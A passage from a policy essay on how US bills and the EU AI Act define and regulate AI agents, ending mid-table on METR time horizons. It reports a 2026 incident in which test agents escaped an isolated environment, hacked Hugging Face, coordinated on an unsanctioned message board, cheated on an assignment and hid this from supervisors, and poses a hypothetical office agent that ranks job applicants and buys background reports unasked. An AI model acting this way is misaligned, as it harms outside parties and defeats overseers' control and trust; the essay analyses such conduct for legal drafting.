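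### Levels of autonomy

In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed ranking agents by how much the agent leaves to the user. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. An approver steps in only when the agent asks for permission or gets stuck. An observer can watch and press an emergency stop.

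"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. For example, a business using a coding agent can switch a person's role from approving the agent's actions to observing them by changing one setting, while the model stays the same. A law could impose heavier duties on a company that chooses a higher level of autonomy.

The weakness is that the autonomy level describes the design, and people may not behave as the designer expected. Someone who clicks "yes" fifty times in a row without reading is classed as an approver but acts as an observer. The law also has to specify whether an agent's approval counts when it approves another agent's commands and a person sees only a daily summary.

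Most official texts outside the United States contain no strict legal definition of AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and China's draft export catalogue identifies advanced agents by the number of steps, agents and tools involved.

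### What the US bills say

| Bill | Words that matter | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" | Incident reports and emergency shutdown orders |
| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control of such model" | What counts as a critical safety incident |
| AI AGENT Act | "expressly authorized by a user"; "scope-limited, and revocable" | A right of access to large online platforms, with duties to the user |
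| Stop Rogue AI Act | "Allow, deny, or revoke an agent's access, actions, and interactions" (sponsor's summary) | Federal standards for organisations that have agents on their networks |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, scheming and long-term autonomous operation (paraphrased) | A federal testing programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | A ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system |

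The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to be able to switch off their systems. Its definition of an AI system includes software that "operates autonomously" by means of AI, but it also includes AI in general, so the reference to autonomy does not narrow it. Coverage depends instead on cost and revenue. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and the company must supply the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

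At two dollars an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, the same amount would buy 1.4 × 10^26, so the threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow.

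Autonomous behaviour matters later, when something goes wrong. A covered company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary could order the company to stop the system and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a June discussion draft, takes almost the opposite approach. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence or autonomy. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) focuses instead on access, arguing that an agent able to use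 someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave much like a fiduciary, who has to put the client's interests first.

A company that wants access to large platforms has a reason to make its product fit this definition rather than evade it. A platform with more than 50 million US customers must let a registered agent manage a user's purchases, posts and settings on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent must follow the user's directions, keep real-time records and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones.

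The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that take control of a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent does not need the official interface, so its maker could avoid registration and the duties that come with it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about finding AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as a response to several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. It would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidance on finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, and monitoring what it does. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) argues that most organisations cannot tell how many unauthorised agents they have, since employees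 can start them and vendors can build them into other software. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. For everyone else the standards would be guidance, so an unclear definition of "agent" would do less harm than it would in a criminal ban.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, before the break-in. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts at these. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, but only in systems that also exceed human cognitive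 performance.

### Five systems under the definitions

The table compares three of the bills with a simple rule covering any software that acts without a person's approval. The chatbot, the coding agent and the fleet are all assumed to use a leading commercial model.

| System | Acts without approval | AI Kill Switch Act | AI AGENT Act | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
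| Scripted office bot | Covered | Not covered | Covered if it manages a user's account on a large platform | Not covered |
| Chatbot with web search | Covered when it searches | Covered | Not covered unless it acts through a user's account | Covered if the model has a banned trait |
| Coding agent | Covered unless someone approves each step | Covered | Usually not covered | Probably covered |
| Fleet of agents | Covered unless someone approves each step | Covered | Depends on what the fleet does | Probably covered |

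The simple rule wrongly covers the thermostat and the office bot, and a developer can remove the coding agent from its scope by adding an approval button. The Kill Switch Act avoids both problems because its scope does not depend on autonomy. It covers the search chatbot as well as the agents, but this does little harm because the main duty is to be able to turn the system off. The shop that uses the coding agent has no such duty because it does not supply the technology to anyone.

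The Kill Switch Act does not cover a large fleet of agents built on a model that was cheap to train. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which at two dollars an hour comes to under $6 million. Even if DeepSeek had spent ten times as much on earlier experiments, a company could run a thousand V3 agents with access to customers' bank accounts without being covered. The Act's coverage does not depend on the number of agents, the tools they use or the passwords they hold.

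The AI AGENT Act probably covers too many small projects. The draft counts a user who runs an agent for herself as a "provider", and providers must register with the FTC before their agents use the official interface. A student who writes a thirty-line script to reorder cat food from a large retailer would need to register. But the draft's limits on delegation are useful for fleets of agents. An agent may not pass its authority to another entity's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent then owes the user the same duties. It is unclear whether the restriction covers a fleet run by one company, since it may apply only to systems "operated by another entity".

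A drafter could combine two of the elements and cover only systems that both choose their own tool calls and have authority to change something outside an isolated workspace. This gives sensible results in all five cases. The thermostat and the office bot don't choose their tool calls, the search chatbot can't change anything, and the coding agent and the fleet are covered once they can reach live systems. The definition would also work for agents that run on cheap models. Its weakness is that it assumes isolated workspaces are really isolated, which proved false for one workspace in July 2026.

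### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a large group of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the agents exploited numerous vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

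Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise. They acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

POLITICO (2026) presented the Kill Switch Act as arriving days after the disclosure. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the hack, which they attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, to argue that their bill was needed. But the printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so its drafters were not responding to the incident. Had the bill been law, there would have been two serious arguments that it did not apply to the hack.

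One question concerns revenue. To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model that first went on sale in 2026 would fall short because it earned nothing in 2025, whether or not customers could use it by July. If the phrase means all of a company's expensive AI systems together, OpenAI would easily meet the threshold. A court could adopt either reading, though the broader one fits the bill's aim and POLITICO's summary, which refers to companies that bring in that much from such technology. The bill also requires the company to make "such technology" available to others, which raises the same question for a model still in testing.

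The other argument concerns testing. An event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | Whether the break-in fits, leaving testing aside |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down | Only if someone gave such an instruction and the agents interfered with it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage | Only with proof of damage on that scale |
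| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Probably, since the agents tried to hide their coordination |
| A loss-of-control scenario | Probably, though OpenAI could dispute whether the goal was unintended |

OpenAI could point out that its agents were being tested the whole time. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents got out. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. I think most readers would agree that the government has the better argument, but an official deciding whether to order an emergency shutdown should not have to work through this dispute first.

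The word "goal" also causes difficulty, because the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If the agents were trying to complete their assignment, they were pursuing OpenAI's goal by forbidden means. METR's account helps the government on this point, because OpenAI presumably had not assigned the agents to work out the scoring. A definition based on unauthorised actions would have avoided the question of whose goal the agents were pursuing.

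The FRONTIER Act would probably have applied to the models if they exceeded its compute threshold. The US House of Representatives print of the bill is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill counts the whole company's revenue, so a new model needs no sales of its own. OpenAI might argue that a model still in testing is not yet "used in interstate or foreign commerce". But the bill requires a developer's safety plan to cover decisions about using a model internally, which suggests that unreleased models count.

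The bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. A separate entry covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". An evaluation of hacking skills would not be exempt just because the agents also deceived their developer. The entry applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a coordinated attack by 700 agents arguably does.

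The FRONTIER Act's wording has the opposite fault. It doesn't define loss of control, so a model that ignores a stop command on a sealed computer might count as an incident, even in a test meant to find out whether it will. Developers run many such tests, and a law that made each failure reportable would discourage them from looking for failures. A drafter could exclude a test for as long as its effects stay inside the test environment. This would exempt the test on the sealed computer but cover the break-in from the moment the agents reached someone else's server.

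Neither bill would have done much to stop the attack while it was happening. OpenAI could already switch off its own agents, but it first had to know what they were doing. Another bill in Senator Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to addressing what failed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as requiring secure testing before advanced models are deployed.

### Verbs or permissions

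A more basic objection is that words such as "decides", "intends" and "pursues" describe a fiction. A model produces text, and the scaffold runs whatever commands the text contains. The Kill Switch Act refers to a system that conceals its "intention". To apply that language, a court would have to determine what a program intended, and engineers do not agree on what evidence would settle that.

On this view, the law should regulate permissions, because a person sets them, a computer records them, and a court can read the record. A rule might require anyone who gives any software the power to delete live customer records to keep a log and get a second approval. The rule would cover a badly written script as well as an AI agent, which would answer Lyria Bennett Moses's complaint that laws about one technology miss the same harm from other sources. It would also place the duty on the business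 that chose to grant the access, such as an online shop, rather than on a model developer that has never heard of that business.

Part of the reply is that these verbs need not refer to a mind. Diplomats used "selecting" for a missile that compares radar signals with a library, without implying that the missile had a mind. A court could treat "pursues a goal" as a description of observable behaviour, such as trying one route after another until the system gains access to a server. Drafters can often avoid such verbs. The phrase "took an action outside its authorisation" covers most of what the Kill Switch Act seems meant to address.

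The break-in itself is a more serious problem for the permissions approach. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face, so an inspector who checked their permissions on the morning of the attack would have found an isolated test environment and no cause for concern. Permissions record what people meant a system to reach, but a system that can find and exploit security flaws can reach more. The rule that combined tool choice with authority outside an isolated workspace has the same problem, unless it covers authority a system can obtain as well as authority someone has given it.

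An agent can also cause harm while acting within its permissions. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who authorizes an agent to book "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The AI AGENT Act requires the agent to respect the user's reasonable expectations, but the bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider bears the loss.

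Permissions therefore seem the better basis for the everyday legal duties of companies that use agents, because the systems are ordinary and their permission settings are mostly accurate. Developers of the most capable models need to plan for what happens when those settings fail, so permissions are a poor basis for rules about such models.

### Would the superintelligence ban cover today's AI?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than the other bills because it would prohibit systems for what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a revised definition.

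| Version | First way to count as superintelligence | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Bill, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

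*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the September summary by Sanders and Casar, would have covered more systems than the bill as introduced. Its test was whether a system matched people across a broad range of mental tasks, which leading models arguably already did, and the phrase "easily modified" would have included models that needed a better scaffold to do so. The introduced version, which Stan (2026) describes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, requires a system to do better than people at most tasks. The result still depends on which people and which tasks a court picks.

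According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also covers today's systems because it bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them is banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan adds that the official summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

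Reason objects that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to do the first two things. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. A broad reading of the word would include AI tools that do modest jobs, such as trying different training settings overnight.

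The sponsors could answer that they mean the precursor test to cover current models. Sanders said in a statement that someone racing towards a cliff has to hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". Someone who believes that will not want to wait until a system has exceeded human ability before banning it.

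Whether the ban is over-inclusive therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop the process that might produce superintelligence, restricting automated AI research makes sense. Hacking ability is less obviously part of that process, and a ban on possessing any system that has it would take the tool away from a bank's security team as well as from an attacker. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for a federal AI agency, criticized the ban but shared much of the sponsors' concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he was open to a temporary pause but thought a permanent ban imposed by one country went too far.

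The sponsors' reply is weaker on advance notice. They compare the penalties, up to 20 years in prison, with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But people who hold plutonium know they have it, while a developer may not learn that a model can hack until after training it, and sometimes not until other people have spent weeks trying to get it to do so. Reason notes that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a developer would not need to have known about the ability to face them. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who had downloaded a published model that turned out to have a listed ability.

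A separate part of the bill makes it much clearer to companies which systems it covers. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell those systems. The pause has the usual strengths and weaknesses of a compute threshold.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This narrower ban would not affect the bank's security team, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining. A workable definition would have to distinguish a coding agent that speeds up a researcher's experiments from a system that chooses the experiments, runs them and trains its successor. The elements of autonomous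 action would help, particularly who starts each experiment and how many the system completes before a person checks the results. But companies move from one to the other gradually, as staff approve increasingly large batches of work, so the bill's drafters would have to choose the point at which research assistance becomes a crime.

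## Rules tied to intended use, and agents with no single use

The EU's AI Act sets compute thresholds for models, but its heaviest duties for finished systems depend on a system's intended use. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers is "high-risk", no matter how it works or how closely people supervise it. EU legislators therefore did not have to distinguish agents from scripts, which is the difficulty in the US bills. But many companies sell agents for no particular purpose, which makes rules based on intended use hard to apply.

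The Act's definition is use-based because the fields it lists, such as hiring and credit, are settings. But a system belongs to a field because of its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. This kind of purpose is much easier to prove than what a holder of chemicals intends, because an official can read the provider's materials, but its weakness is that the provider writes them.

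### Classifying an agent

The Act does not define "agent", and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls its own views on the subject "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the omission a deliberate choice of technology-neutral drafting. In practice, a company has to work through these steps:

1. Check that the product is an AI system. Nearly every agent is, because it infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings.
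2. Check that it does nothing the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation.
3. Check whether it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. If that product needs an outside assessment before sale, the system is high-risk.
4. Compare its intended purpose with Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. A match normally makes the system high-risk.
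5. See whether an exemption applies. A provider can exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these steps to hiring.

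| What the system does | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Arranges interview times | Exempt |
| Files CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Confirms an applicant's professional licence with the official register | Exempt |
| Scores applicants and produces a "top 5" | High-risk |
| Helps a job-seeker improve a CV | Outside the hiring category, because the job-seeker controls it |

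These examples work well for software that does one job. A general agent could do all five in an afternoon.

Under the draft guidelines, adding a human approver does not change a system's classification, although it would take the system outside many definitions of autonomy. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into modules that look harmless, because the European Commission would assess them together as one system. It would do the same for a group of agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This partly answers Weitzel's complaint that AI laws leave "system" undefined. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version only by the end of 2026.

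The larger gap is in the list itself, which does not include maintaining a shop's website. An online shop's coding agent is therefore normally not high-risk, even if it holds the password to the live customer database. Nannini and colleagues observe that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meetings can share a design but come with completely different legal duties. This makes sense where the harm comes from the setting, as with unfair hiring, but less sense for an agent that can break into servers, since that ability is dangerous in any setting.

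### What each company owes

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Document the model and its limits for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk carry further duties |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and security; complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before sale; register the system; monitor it and report serious incidents |
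| Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; keep its logs for at least six months; tell applicants that it is helping to decide about them |

The provider has the most duties, and for hiring systems it carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company can have more than one role, so one that makes a model and also sells an agent built on it has both sets of duties.

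### The office agent and the vacancy

Suppose a software firm sells an office agent that reads email, edits documents and manages calendars. A company buys it, and the office manager connects it to the company mailbox and types "we need a new bookkeeper, please fill the vacancy". The agent finds 140 applications, scores them and invites the top five to interviews. The manager never asked for a ranking and sees only five names in the calendar.

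Evaluating job candidates is a listed use. The exemptions do not apply, because scoring people's suitability for a job is more than a procedural or preparatory task and is also profiling. Whether the agent was a high-risk system and when it became one depend on what the seller had told its customers.

| What the seller's materials convey | Status when sold | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
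| The agent is for any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk | The seller |
| The terms of service forbid hiring, but a sales video shows the agent sorting CVs | High-risk | The seller |
| Every document clearly and consistently rules out hiring | Not high-risk | The buyer, if its instruction changed the intended purpose; otherwise nobody |

In the first two cases, the manager's instruction changed nothing. The draft guidelines treat a general-use product as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms is not enough if the marketing suggests those uses. The provider must classify the product before the first sale, so the agent was high-risk before anyone used it for hiring. The buyer has only a deployer's duties.

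This gives applicants a clear person to hold to account, but it is so broad that a florist who buys the same agent to reorder ribbon is also using a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues say the seller can either restrict the product, both by contract and technically, or build it to the strictest standard that its foreseeable uses would require. Many sellers will probably prefer to exclude hiring, credit and the other listed uses, which leads to the third case.

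Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a buyer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether an office manager who types a one-sentence instruction to an agent changes its intended purpose.

A manager who instructs the agent to help with hiring arguably changes its intended purpose, because the buyer alone chose that use. Applicants would otherwise lose their protection whenever a seller wrote a careful exclusion. However, the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, which the manager did not alter, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside that purpose. A company that runs every vacancy through the agent using a saved template has plainly given it a new purpose, but the case is much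 weaker for a single instruction. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the matter.

The Act works poorly here whether or not the buyer became the provider. If it did, it should have completed a conformity assessment before using the agent for hiring, but the agent may have finished ranking the applicants within minutes. The buyer would also lack the information it needs, because a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to hand over its documentation. If the buyer did not become the provider, nobody has the Act's high-risk duties for this ranking, although data protection and equality law still apply.

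The example gets harder if the manager asks the agent only to "deal with the inbox", and the agent finds the applications and ranks them without being asked to. No one then intended the agent to be used for hiring. A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply when the system, rather than its maker or user, chooses the task.

### What changed in 2026

The example is hypothetical for now, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

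| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the new date are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits a machine whose design is final when it is sold. The seller of an office agent, however, may replace the agent's model every few months, which looks like a significant change. Adding a tool may not look like one, even though it can change what the agent can do more than a new model does.

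The amendments also specified what a seller must give a buyer who takes over as provider: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A seller that fails to provide these can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the amendments kept the exception for sellers that rule out high-risk use, so the stronger duty doesn't help the buyer in the third case.

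Another amendment points to a different way of handling products with no single use. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans selling systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. EU legislators added this function-based test because a purpose test alone would have missed general image generators. A similar test for agents could cover a product that readily ranks job applicants, whatever purpose the seller states, unless the seller had effectively blocked that use.

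### Tools chosen at run time

While scoring the bookkeepers, the office agent might find a website that sells reports on people's online history and buy one for each applicant. Neither the agent's seller nor the manager chose that website. The website's owner supplies no AI model or system, so the owner is not a provider under the Act.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call such suppliers perhaps the hardest part of the problem, because their tools are central to what agents can do but mostly escape regulation. The Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a tool or service for it, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. Read literally, the rule requires the office agent's seller to have an agreement with the report website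 before the agent has found the site.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's basic method is poorly suited to agents because it classifies a model or system at a fixed time, while an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it acquires later. They want regulators to keep monitoring how agents behave after release, and to use the law that already governs those surroundings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

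*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider should therefore start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

A provider can write that inventory for an agent with twenty fixed tools, but not for one with an open web browser and a command line, which can reach or write tools that did not exist when the provider made the list. If taken seriously, the requirement would force providers of high-risk agents to limit the tools in advance and enforce those limits outside the model. An agent that only sorts email, for example, would get permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. A law based on intended use therefore depends on permissions, because the provider cannot otherwise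 show that the agent stays within its purpose.

### Combined systems and open-weight models

Suppose the agent ranks women returning from maternity leave near the bottom. The model gives some weight to gaps in employment. A CV-reading tool from a second company labels those gaps "inactive". The seller's scaffold instructs the model to favour "reliable" candidates, and the buyer supplied ten years of its own hiring records as a guide. Each part might pass a reasonable test on its own, and the bias appears only when the parts work together.

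The model's maker did not know this combination existed, so it could not have tested it. The seller knows the scaffold but cannot see how the model was trained, and the buyer sees five names. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, in which no participant has a full view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The draft guidelines treat the parts as one system, which makes the combination high-risk, but they leave unclear who put it together, especially if the buyer connected the CV tool and the agent chose when to use it.

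Product law usually holds the final assembler responsible, which at least makes clear who is responsible. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. The advantage is that oversight would apply where the parts meet. But the company that runs this layer may be the eighty-person buyer, the participant least able to test a model.

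Supervision is also divided. Since the July amendments, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most agents whose model and system come from the same company. If a small firm builds its agent on someone else's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority generally supervises the agent. In both cases, a national authority supervises the buyer, unless the buyer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

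Rules tied to intended use are harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A company that offers a model through an API can see some of how customers use it, change its safeguards and cut off an abusive account. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run. Authorities can have a company restrict access to its API, but this does not affect a model on the user's own computer. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little extra training will usually not count as the model's new provider, because that status requires more than a third of the original training compute.

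The contract rule also fits open-weight models poorly. It exempts open-source suppliers, but not for general-purpose models, so the seller of a high-risk agent appears to need a written agreement with the maker of a model it downloaded. That maker may never have heard of the seller, and a standard open-source licence normally does not oblige the maker to help. Yet elsewhere the Act excuses makers of open-source models from documenting them for companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk.

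With open weights, a seller can test the exact copy it will use and keep that copy unchanged for years, whereas the maker of a hosted model may alter it overnight. This could make compliance easier for the seller of a hiring agent with stable tools. Open weights create difficulty mainly when people do not intend to comply.

### Regulating the developer as an entity

In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. Under this entity-based approach, the law covers a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. The company's duties concern how it manages risk across its work. Bank supervision is a rough parallel, since regulators examine how a bank is run as well as the individual products it sells.

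Under this approach, nobody has to decide what an agent is, what it is for or whether a new tool has turned it into a different system. Spending appears in company accounts, and a firm cannot reduce it by renaming a product or selling the scaffold separately. The duties can also cover what happens before release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's agents were in such a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it is likely to lead to the same dispute as the Kill Switch Act's exception for tests. A law that applied to the company would avoid that dispute.

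Gardhouse and colleagues see California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as steps toward entity-based law, because the heavier duties depend on the developer's size. That is only partly right, since both laws still apply only to developers with a model above a compute threshold. A purely entity-based law would also cover a large developer whose models all fell below that threshold.

They object that such laws may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies develop or deploy. In the office example, the agent's seller and the company hiring a bookkeeper would both be far too small to be covered. The model's maker might be covered, but a company-wide plan for preventing catastrophes would not help an applicant whom the agent had wrongly rejected. This is not a strong criticism of Ball and Ramakrishnan, because their proposal concerns frontier development and leaves room for separate rules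 on hiring.

The objection is stronger when a small company poses a severe danger. A firm with thirty employees could download a strong open-weight model and remove its safeguards for far less than a frontier developer spends. Supporters of entity-based rules can reply that the largest developers usually reach dangerous abilities first, so supervising them gives governments time to prepare before smaller firms catch up. How much time depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

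## How a regulator can prove that a system has a capability

A law that covers systems based on what they can do needs a test for that ability, and many companies would prefer their systems to fail it. If a statute covered any AI agent that "can carry out long software tasks without help", someone would have to decide how long the tasks must be, how often the agent must succeed and which tools it gets. The best-known attempt to measure such an ability with one number is the time horizon, developed by METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

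### How METR times a task

METR researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not show how long an agent can work alone, and that agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

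METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. It collects tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite had 228 tasks before an update in November 2026.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.

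The formula for the curve is log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t), where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A more capable agent has a higher α. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

The human times are less reliable than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The people METR did time had never seen the code, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. A programmer who has worked at the online shop for years might fix the Canadian checkout page in twenty minutes, while a newcomer might need two hours. A statute that measures tasks in hours should specify which workers' hours it uses.

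### One agent on both sides of a legal limit

Suppose the statute covers any agent with a time horizon of at least one hour. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

These two values give the slope, β. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% success rate and 1.386 at 80%. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.454 doublings, so β is 1.386 ÷ 2.454, or about 0.565. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than a 137-minute one, so its log-odds are 0.565 × 1.19 = 0.67, and GPT-5's chance of success is about 66%.

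| Success rate the law requires | GPT-5's horizon | Covered by a one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
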